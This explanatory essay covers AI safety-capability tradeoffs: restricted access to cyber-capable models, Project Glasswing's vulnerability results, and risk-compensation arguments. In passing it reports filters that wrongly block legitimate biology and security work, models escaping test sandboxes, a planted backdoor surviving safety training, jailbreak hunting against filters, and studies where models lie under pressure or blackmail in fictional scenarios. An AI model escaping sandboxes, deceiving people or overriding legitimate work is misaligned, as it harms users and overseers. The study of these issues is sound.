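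Better judgement could also reduce the amount of useful work a model does. Suppose a company runs 1,000 security tests, 10 of which mistakenly use a real network. A more cautious model stops in 9 of those 10, but also in 50 of the 990 proper tests. If it abandons every test it stops, the company loses about 5 per cent of its legitimate tests to prevent nine break-ins. If the model instead pauses and asks, and a tester needs ten minutes to check the connection, the 59 pauses take less than ten hours of work in total. The tenth break-in still happens unless somebody has also disconnected the network from the internet.

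## Giving the full capability only to some users

A model usually can't see who is using it. A request to break into a hospital's server may read the same whether it comes from the hospital's own security tester or from a thief, and even a model with excellent judgement can judge only from the conversation. Developers can instead check the users and give the full capability only to people they have some reason to trust. If this works, the tester can use the skill and the thief can't, whereas removing the skill from the model would take it away from both.

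The strictest approach is to give a model only to a few chosen partners. Developers can also open it to any professional who proves who they are and what they do, or release it to everyone behind a filter, a separate AI system that blocks dangerous requests.

Customers can benefit from a model without interacting with it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the company's restricted model in the background. A customer might receive a suggested patch for its own code but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Customers lose most of the model's flexibility but still get the help that many defenders want.

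### The same model with and without filters

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model to selected partners and said it did not plan to release it generally. Two months later it released the next version under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, both are the same underlying model, so they differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them.

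| At launch in June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Anyone | Selected defenders and infrastructure providers |
| Cybersecurity requests | Filters pass them to an older model | Filters lifted |
| Biology and chemistry requests | An older model answers most of them | Filters lifted only for selected researchers, at a later date |
| Price per million tokens | $10 for input, $50 for output | The same |

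The cybersecurity filter works in two stages, according to SC Media. The first checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. The second, a classifier, makes the final decision about anything the first has flagged. If the classifier rejects the request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

With the filters set to block, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests, and didn't find one, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely. It hopes to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch the people who use them, and it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to help do so.

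Anyone whose request the filter stops gets a weaker model, so the filter still reduces capability for that person. The loss can be large. On Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 completed an exploit about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's own scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80 per cent of the time.

The restricted models have improved since then. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and says the model is better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of a test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

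### What filters cost the people they stop

In Anthropic's early data, Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. This figure includes justified interventions, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a wrongful intervention. The company admits it made the filters stricter than ideal so that it could release the model sooner.

An average over all users also doesn't show how often the filter affects people who work in the filtered subjects. Suppose biologists account for 100 of every 10,000 sessions and the filter intervenes in 90 of those. That adds less than 1 percentage point to the overall rate, but the biologists lose the better model in nine sessions out of ten. Anthropic did in fact have Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry requests, so a vaccine researcher could pay for Fable 5 and rarely get its help with vaccines. At launch, Anthropic was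 still planning a programme to lift these filters for a small number of researchers.

Security staff can still use the public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through alerts. But the filters may stop them from exploiting a flaw to confirm that it is real, or from attacking a client's network when the client has hired them to do so. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, acknowledged at Fable 5's launch that it might also turn away some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

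Filters also take computing power. Anthropic didn't say how much in its announcement, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same price, so customers don't see the cost on their bills. A developer can keep the extra computing low with the two-stage design. Suppose the first check adds 1 per cent to the computing power needed for an answer and the second adds 20 per cent. If the second runs on only 5 per cent of requests, the two together add 2 per cent on average, compared with at least 20 per cent if the second ran on every request.

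Keeping customers' data for 30 days has a price too. Anthropic admits that this rule has hurt it with customers.

### Proving who you are

Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the requirements, which become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous.

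| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

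An individual applicant needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without well-known credentials has to show that it has been in business for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. A large company can gather these documents fairly easily, but a skilled tester who works alone can't get Red Team access at all.

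Decisions on Red Team applications currently take more than two weeks because of high demand. The delay is a nuisance for a firm planning next spring's tests, but access that arrives weeks later is useless to a firm whose client is under attack today, so companies that expect to need it have to apply in advance. Anthropic also warns approved users that the filters may still block some permitted work.

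Identity checks can't show what somebody will do next. A certified tester might sell the flaws he finds, and a thief might steal an honest tester's login. Several of the programme's rules are meant to limit the damage. Users must replace their access keys at least every seven days, Anthropic keeps records of most use to look for abuse, and each organisation on the two higher levels can give access to only a limited number of people.

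OpenAI also has two tiers of access. Axios reported in June that the company was vetting security researchers and organisations for access to models that might speed up their defensive work. Mosk (2026) writes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the public version of GPT-5.5 restricts high-risk cyber uses and that only vetted professionals can get a less restricted version.

### Project Glasswing

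The largest trial of restricted access so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic expected other developers to build models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview before long, and it wanted the makers of important software to find and fix flaws in their products first.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic gave the partners credits for using it and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

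Anthropic's first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), came out on 22 May. By then the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

These are the partners' own counts, and most of the flaws were still secret, so the open-source results are easier to check. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Human experts, nearly all from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real flaws but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were serious, so the model often overstated severity.

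Repairs were far behind. Anthropic had told the people who maintain the software about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

### Why repairs fell behind

A model can examine thousands of software projects for flaws at once, but people do most of the work that follows. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainers then have to design a patch that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. According to Anthropic, patching a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average.

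Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. A company that fixes its own code has paid staff and doesn't have to coordinate with strangers. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Business customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Having someone available to do the work evidently mattered more here than the strength of the model.

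Anthropic also pointed out that the figures were early. Maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and most of that time had yet to pass. By November the 90 days had passed for the reports from May, and the newer figures show how much the delay explains. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's totals for 22 May, which include flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for 2 November on the same dashboard.

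| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched has doubled, but the number waiting for a patch has roughly tripled. The comparison is a little rough, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. The dashboard covers all Claude models, which by November had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 per cent to be real. Many confirmed flaws had not reached the maintainers, because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

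The 94.2 per cent figure also somewhat overstates how often the model gives maintainers something worth doing. It measures how often the model is right, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, and more than 1,600 marked as duplicates. He also reports that the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being security flaws. Another six were minor, and nine were awaiting a decision.

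The ledger and the dashboard give different numbers of fixes, and neither is impressive. Garrity's other main argument is weaker. He tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic had found and learned that attackers had exploited only two, which he takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders were succeeding in finding flaws before attackers did.

Anthropic has responded by spending more on repairs. In August it set up a $35 million fund of credits, partly for patching widely used open-source projects. The credits pay for the use of Claude, which can draft patches, but not for the time volunteers spend reading them.

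### Comparing firms with and without access

None of these counts shows what would have happened without the programme. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tried to find out by comparing 13 large firms and organisations in Project Glasswing (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that could not join. Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from all of its models since September 2025. The Chinese firms still had AI tools, but Chinese models were well behind Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws.

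Mosk counted the software flaws that each firm disclosed every month from October 2025 to September 2026. If N is that number, his main equation is:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

The firm effect accounts for some firms always disclosing more than others, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect every firm. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has officially joined and 0 otherwise. β measures how much faster disclosures grew at the firms with access. Mosk estimates it at 0.784, and since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures at these firms more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. For a firm that used to disclose 29 flaws a month, this means about 36 more each month.

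Disclosures of high-impact flaws alone rose about two and a half times. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that make a program crash. The number of flaws that firms credited to their own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32, which suggests that the teams were finding new flaws with the model and not just publishing other people's reports. When Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

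He also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, and there the increase was only about 40 per cent and less certain. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. The gap between Glasswing and Chinese firms was also much smaller in April and May than later, so the shorter period may explain much of why this increase is smaller. In a separate check, Mosk added nine Russian firms, which had disclosed ten flaws between them, and the results hardly changed.

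### Whether attackers gained from the disclosures

Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, so doubling the number of disclosures could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, according to Mosk's comparison with the 26 large non-Chinese firms. (He had to use those firms because the records show too few early attacks on Chinese products.)

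Both can be true because the total number of flaws grew. If attackers exploit 6 flaws out of 400 and later 6 out of 1,200, the share falls from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent, but nobody is safer. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the fall in the share as suggestive, not established. Encouragingly, attackers don't seem to have used the additional flaws in the first three months after publication. The numbers are small, though, so they rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms but not a moderate rise or fall.

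Access to Mythos Preview may still reduce attacks later. Before the programme began, attackers had probably already developed most of the exploits they used between April and September, and a flaw that a firm fixed in May can't be used in an attack next year. But the number of flaws with publicly available exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures, so attackers had more ready-made tools to choose from, even if they didn't use more of them.

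Mosk found no sign that firms took longer to repair flaws after the launch, but his data include only flaws that someone fixed and disclosed. There could still be a long queue of unrepaired flaws, as there is in open-source software. The 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May.

Two other limits make the study less conclusive. Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers rather than choosing firms at random, and these companies also have some of the best security teams and might have increased their disclosures anyway. Chinese firms are smaller and have to follow stricter disclosure rules. Mosk's method accounts for differences that stay constant, but not for everything that changed in 2026. He also doesn't observe whether anyone installed the patches. A hospital that never updates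 its computers gets no safer when Microsoft finds a flaw, and may be less safe once attackers can read about it.

The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that restricted access helped these firms find and disclose more flaws, but it has not yet shown that their customers suffered fewer attacks.

### How long a head start lasts

A head start ends when someone else builds an equally capable model and releases it without the same restrictions. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

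Some rivals were close from the start. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On the test with 898 flaws, it produced 120 working exploits, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview. Chinese models were further behind. Mosk cites a US government test in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 21.4. The AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 and another leading Chinese model were four to seven months behind American models on cyber tasks. Both are open-weight models, so once one catches up, no filter or identity check can control who uses it.

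The value of the head start depends on how much people can repair in that time. Between 22 May and 2 November, open-source maintainers patched 532 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, about 100 a month. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 would take them nearly four years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since some of these flaws don't need a patch and maintainers may get faster with better tools. Even at four times that rate, they would need almost a year, not counting new reports.

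Firms with large security teams can make good use of a six-month lead, but volunteers mostly can't unless they get more help. For open-source software, paying people to review patches would probably do more for safety than keeping the model restricted for a few more months.

Giving defenders access a few months early is useful even if the lead is temporary, because the flaws they repair will stay repaired when rival models arrive. A developer that releases its model to everyone on the first day lets attackers use it during those months too.

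### Who stays exposed

Restricted access protects more people than the few who receive the model. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits. Outside researchers may have spread the benefit further. These are people who search other companies' software for flaws and often receive a reward for each one. According to Mosk, researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. It seems that when the large firms began finding their own flaws, the researchers moved to software that the model hadn't reached. (Part of the decline may be older than the programme, since their reports on the Glasswing firms had already been drifting down in 2025.)

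But some organisations write their own software or depend on suppliers that lack access. In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. The October programme brings the number with access closer to that figure, but people must apply and qualify.

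Small organisations also worried that they would not hear about flaws the partners had found. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its policy in May amid pressure from lawmakers and others over limits on sharing these findings. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. This was a reasonable request, because sharing a warning is much less dangerous than sharing the model.

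Whether to give Chinese firms access is a harder question. Anthropic has reason to fear that a hostile government would use the model for attacks. Chinese law also requires firms to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, so whatever they found with the model would quickly reach the state. But people all over the world use Chinese routers and cameras. Mosk notes that the flaws attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in such devices, which criminals infect in large numbers and use for further attacks. Leaving these devices insecure also endangers people in the countries that have access to the model.

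A compromise would be to send Chinese manufacturers reports of flaws in their products without giving them the model. Open-source maintainers already receive such reports. This would share some of the model's findings but not its ability to attack, although the manufacturers would still have to fix the flaws before anyone else exploited them.

### Who decides

Anthropic chose its first partners itself, and organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those given access. A company that can choose which banks and power stations to protect first has influence that normally belongs to governments. Anthropic may choose well, and it knows more about the model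 than anybody else, but organisations it turns down have no independent body to appeal to. Anthropic can also withdraw access to the Cyber Verification Program, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Governments can also decide who has access, and they don't always decide better than companies do. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic believed that someone had found a way around the filters, which it said revealed only a few minor flaws that other public models could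 also find. The government may have known more than it told the company.

The suspension also cut off the defenders whom the government and Anthropic had been working together to equip. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Anthropic later restored both models. A hospital that relies on a restricted model needs a plan for losing access, and it can depend more on patches it has already installed than on a subscription to the model.

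At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be best suited to run large security projects in the medium term. For now, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest level of access. The government's involvement adds a check on Anthropic, but it does little to help a water company in a country that the US government doesn't trust.

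## How safer systems can raise the total risk

A safety measure can make each use of a system less dangerous and still lead to more harm, because people then use the system more. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners but offered the filtered Claude Fable 5 to everyone. To take invented numbers, suppose that a filter makes each user 99 per cent less likely to do serious harm, but the number of users rises from 10,000 to 2 million. Each user is then one-hundredth as likely to do serious harm, but there are 200 times as many users, so the expected harm doubles.

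The release may still be right, since 2 million people also get the benefits. But the developer can't judge that by looking only at how safe each use is.

### Safety methods that make better products

Training on human feedback, in which people score a model's answers, is the best-known safety method that also made models more useful. Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s. According to Nielsen, earlier chatbots were often offensive, and this training made ChatGPT much more polite, which helped it become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history.

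The training can also improve a model's abilities. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites a study in which the training lowered scores on general tests for models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised them for models with 13 billion and 52 billion.

Nielsen calls most work of this kind *market-supplied safety*, because companies will pay for it to make their products acceptable to customers and governments. Well-behaved products bring in money, which pays for more powerful systems, and those systems speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies. Since Nielsen thinks any deep understanding of the world is dual use, he expects this even if the company's own models behave perfectly. Other people can build similar systems without the restraints, or remove the restraints from existing ones. He cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues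 retrained an open model for a few hundred dollars so that it gave far more help with pandemic viruses.

Nielsen compares alignment research to a swimmer's arm exercises. A swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics should strengthen them, but one who only does arm exercises will end up with big biceps and swim badly. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. He would prefer people to work on safety that the market doesn't pay for, such as better governance, a slowdown, and defences outside the AI companies.

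In 2023, Christiano defended his research by arguing that researchers have to solve the simple problems before they can study the harder ones. He also thought developers could have made chatbots nearly as useful without human feedback, by training them to imitate good conversations. In his view, ChatGPT caused such a stir mostly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought holding the method back might have slowed progress for a while, then made it more sudden later. He guessed, "wildly", that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

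One critic replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which had an effect similar to investing an extra $10 billion in AI research. Christiano answered that people would have noticed the progress soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. They disagree mostly about what would have happened if ChatGPT had not been released in 2022, which nobody can test.

If companies will pay for this work anyway, a researcher who refuses to do it hardly slows AI down, which also weakens part of Nielsen's case. That is a good reason to work on something else, but it doesn't suggest that one more alignment researcher does much damage. Nielsen's criticism applies better to the pioneers. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so the market was not yet supplying the work.

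### Safety scores that follow capability

If safety and capability are closely linked, more capable models should do better on safety tests even when nobody has worked specifically on their safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They gave 26 chat models twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety test.

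A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are the same, and zero means they are unrelated. A negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe.

| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
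| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge related to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. Ordinary capability tests correlate with each other at 67.5 per cent on average, so a "truthfulness" test that correlates with capability at 81.2 per cent measures much the same thing as a test of knowledge. The paper's title, "Safetywashing", refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

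The correlation between calibration and accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. One common measure of calibration had a 95.5 per cent correlation with the language models' accuracy, while another had only a 20.1 per cent correlation.

A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability, since a model with more medical knowledge probably does recommend fewer dangerous doses. But a company can get a higher score on such a test just by building a larger model, which will also have more knowledge about weapons. The correlations also don't show how any particular safety method affects capability, because they compare different models rather than the same model with and without the method.

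Later studies mostly agree that more capable models do not automatically behave better. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from knowledge. It tested models on facts both neutrally and under pressure to mislead someone, and counted an answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicted what the model otherwise seemed to believe. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3 per cent) but less honest (−59.9 per cent).

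*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge tended to complete more tasks (a correlation of 60 per cent) but to behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets (−44 per cent). When the researchers expanded the sample to 40 models, the second correlation shrank to an uncertain −16 per cent. Models with similar knowledge often differed in safety depending on who had developed them.

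Whether more capable models are safer seems to depend a lot on training. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, but the larger Gemini 3 models were slightly less sycophantic than the smaller ones. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), larger models were worse at resisting attacks in the Llama and Qwen families but better in the Gemma family. According to *aiXamine* (2026), models with the same architecture but different safety training often differed more than models from different companies. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights in people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

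These results are evidence against the idea that safety research is just capability research. If capability doesn't make models honest, researchers have to work on honesty separately, and that work need not make models more powerful. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that some simple methods improved honesty.

### When developers spend safety on performance

Even if a safety method adds no capability, developers may respond to it by taking more risk. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022), by Robert Trager and four co-authors, models this response. A developer in the model can get more performance by accepting less safety. A breakthrough in safety research makes every level of performance safer than before. The developer can then leave its system as it is and keep all the extra safety, or trade some of it for more performance.

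People often take more risk when an activity becomes safer, which researchers call *risk compensation*. For example, a driver wearing a seat belt may drive a little faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that risk compensation usually removes only part of the safety benefit, but that competition between AI companies can remove all of it.

Suppose that the AI systems now in use bring a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year, and that a new method halves the danger at every level of capability. If developers changed nothing else, the risk would fall to 1 per cent. Instead, they deploy more capable systems, which would have been three times as dangerous as the old ones without the method:

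2% × 3 × ½ = 3%

The total risk has risen by half, even though the method works as promised. The risk would have stayed at 2 per cent if the new systems had been only twice as dangerous without the method, and it would have fallen if they had been less dangerous than that.

A very simple model shows why a developer might use up a safety gain completely. Suppose that a system with performance p earns its developer p if all goes well and nothing if there is a disaster. Each unit of performance adds c to the chance of disaster. The developer can then expect to earn:

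p × (1 − cp)

This is largest when p = 1/(2c). The chance of disaster, cp, is then one half, whatever the value of c. If research halves c, the developer doubles p and the risk stays the same. (The risk is absurdly high because this developer has nothing to lose in a disaster except its earnings.)

The result changes if there is a limit to the performance that anyone can achieve. In this table, the limit is 80.

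| Danger per unit of performance | Performance the developer chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.8% | 62.5 | 50% |
| 0.625% | 80 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 80 | 40% |
| 0.25% | 80 | 20% |

Reducing the danger per unit from 1 to 0.625 per cent doesn't make the public any safer, because the developer uses the whole gain to increase performance. At 0.625 per cent, the developer can't build anything stronger, so further safety research lowers the risk.

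Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already building the most powerful systems they can. A small improvement is more likely to backfire with companies that were holding back because of the danger.

The example in which total risk rises to 3 per cent is extreme. In Trager's model, total risk can rise only if the method works at all levels of performance and a particular rule decides who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation calls this case "highly unlikely to apply in practice", so losing part of the safety benefit is a more realistic worry. But the model leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the limit on performance, as training on human feedback may have done.

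Risk compensation also occurs only if fear of disaster holds developers back, and theorists disagree about whether it does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. In that model, making AI safer could start a race that fear had prevented.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally, a company gains no protection by letting its rival go first. Companies therefore race however bad the catastrophe would be. If Tan is right, making AI safer does not encourage companies to race, because the danger was not deterring them.

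These conclusions may apply at different times. Tan's model describes a race already under way. Tan also cites an earlier model of the period before a race. In that model, countries can agree to hold back if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Safety research could weaken such an agreement, but the agreement may no longer exist once the race has started.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition affects how much risk people take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponents had done. A simple game is weak evidence about large companies, but it suggests that a method that helps one company get ahead could make its rivals less careful.

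The essay *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* (the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that safety research may help reckless companies if mainly cautious ones adopt it. Suppose a cautious company and a reckless one each have half the market, with risks of 4 and 10 per cent, so the average risk is 7 per cent. The cautious company halves its risk to 2 per cent, but the measures drive away so many customers that its share falls to a fifth. The average risk then rises to 8.4 per cent. This can't happen if the cautious company loses no customers, so methods with a low safety tax have an advantage here.

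Developers can also give up extra performance for safety. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, capability research increases the safety budget of a rushed but reasonable developer. For example, a company with a comfortable lead can accept a slower but safer system. *Information in risky technology races*, which describes a related model, warns against trusting any single model too much, including its own.

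### The climber who wants chalk

A safety measure might also postpone a failure until the system is more powerful and can do more damage. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because it would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

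They make the same argument about AI:

1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument is not an objection to safety measures in general. It doesn't apply to sterilising a scalpel, for example, because that doesn't make the scalpel more dangerous over time.

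Whether a disaster is certain depends on how quickly safety improves. If the chance of a disaster stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63 per cent, and over a long enough time a disaster is practically certain. If the chance starts at 1 per cent but halves every year, the yearly chances add up to no more than 2 per cent, so there will probably never be a disaster.

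Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that safety can keep improving like this. People write the rules, program the safeguards and operate the off switches, and there is a limit to how reliable people can be. They also think safety takes more precision than harm, because the target for safety keeps shrinking and a miss in any direction could do damage. Asteroids are an exception, since aiming one at Earth is harder than pushing one away.

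Measurements on small models give the optimists some support. Canale reanalysed data on simple text classifiers and found that a model ten times as large needed only about four times as much computing power to keep the success rate of attacks below 10 per cent. But a hidden fault planted in other models, of up to 72 billion parameters, survived safety training at four of five sizes when the training did not target its trigger. Canale makes no claim about leading models. Developers may be able to keep up with known faults and still miss one that causes a disaster.

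The argument can hold even if failure is not certain. Suppose that without a safety measure, a weak system will fail and kill 10,000 people. With it, there is some chance that a much stronger system will later kill 10 million. The measure lowers the expected number of deaths only if that chance is below 1 in 1,000. But if the stronger system would also save a million lives when it works, the measure is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below about 9 per cent.

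The climber will probably stop after a minor fall, but an AI company may not. Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, won't slow the race, because the winner will still take almost everything. If Tan is right, refusing to make AI systems safer would add an earlier disaster without preventing the later one.

Cappelen and his co-authors consider a similar objection. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and you can stop only the first attack. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but you should obviously save it. They reply that later AI disasters may not be inevitable, and that an attack on the village might lead the town to protect itself. Their case therefore depends on whether people learn from small disasters. After Claude models broke into real systems in the summer of 2026, Anthropic kept building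 more powerful ones, but it says that Mythos 5.2 is less likely to break out of a test environment. That suggests developers repair faults without stopping, though these incidents were all far smaller than a disaster with 10,000 deaths.

The argument assumes that AI will keep getting more powerful until it fails. A developer that uses safety measures and then stops at a certain level of power, like a climber who stops on a ledge, avoids the worse failure that more power would bring. There may also be a level of power above which a failure can't get any worse. The philosophers accept that the argument would not apply above that level, but they doubt that AI has one.

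They also accept that fixing handles to the rock could be a good idea. Handles make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. Hardening is similar, because it still helps when other safety measures have failed.

### What developers would do without the safety work

The most important reply to all these arguments is that developers may deploy unsafe systems anyway. In Tan's model, rivals deploy even when they expect the result to be bad, because they fear coming second. As safety research nears completion, their choices move closer to what would be best for society. If real companies behave like this, refusing to do safety research leaves the public with the same powerful systems and fewer protections.

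Customers hold companies back to some extent. Few hospitals would buy a system that regularly mixed up patients' records, so fixing this fault could greatly increase sales. Customers have much less reason to refuse a system that might cause a catastrophe once in a thousand years, since they may never see any sign of the problem. Work on everyday faults is therefore more likely to speed up AI development than work on preventing rare disasters.

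*Safety and General Capabilities*, from a textbook on AI safety, advises researchers to choose work that improves safety more than capability. Removing dangerous knowledge and letting a system check that a stop command is genuine both qualify, since neither makes the system better at its tasks. But either measure can still encourage a company to release the system more widely.

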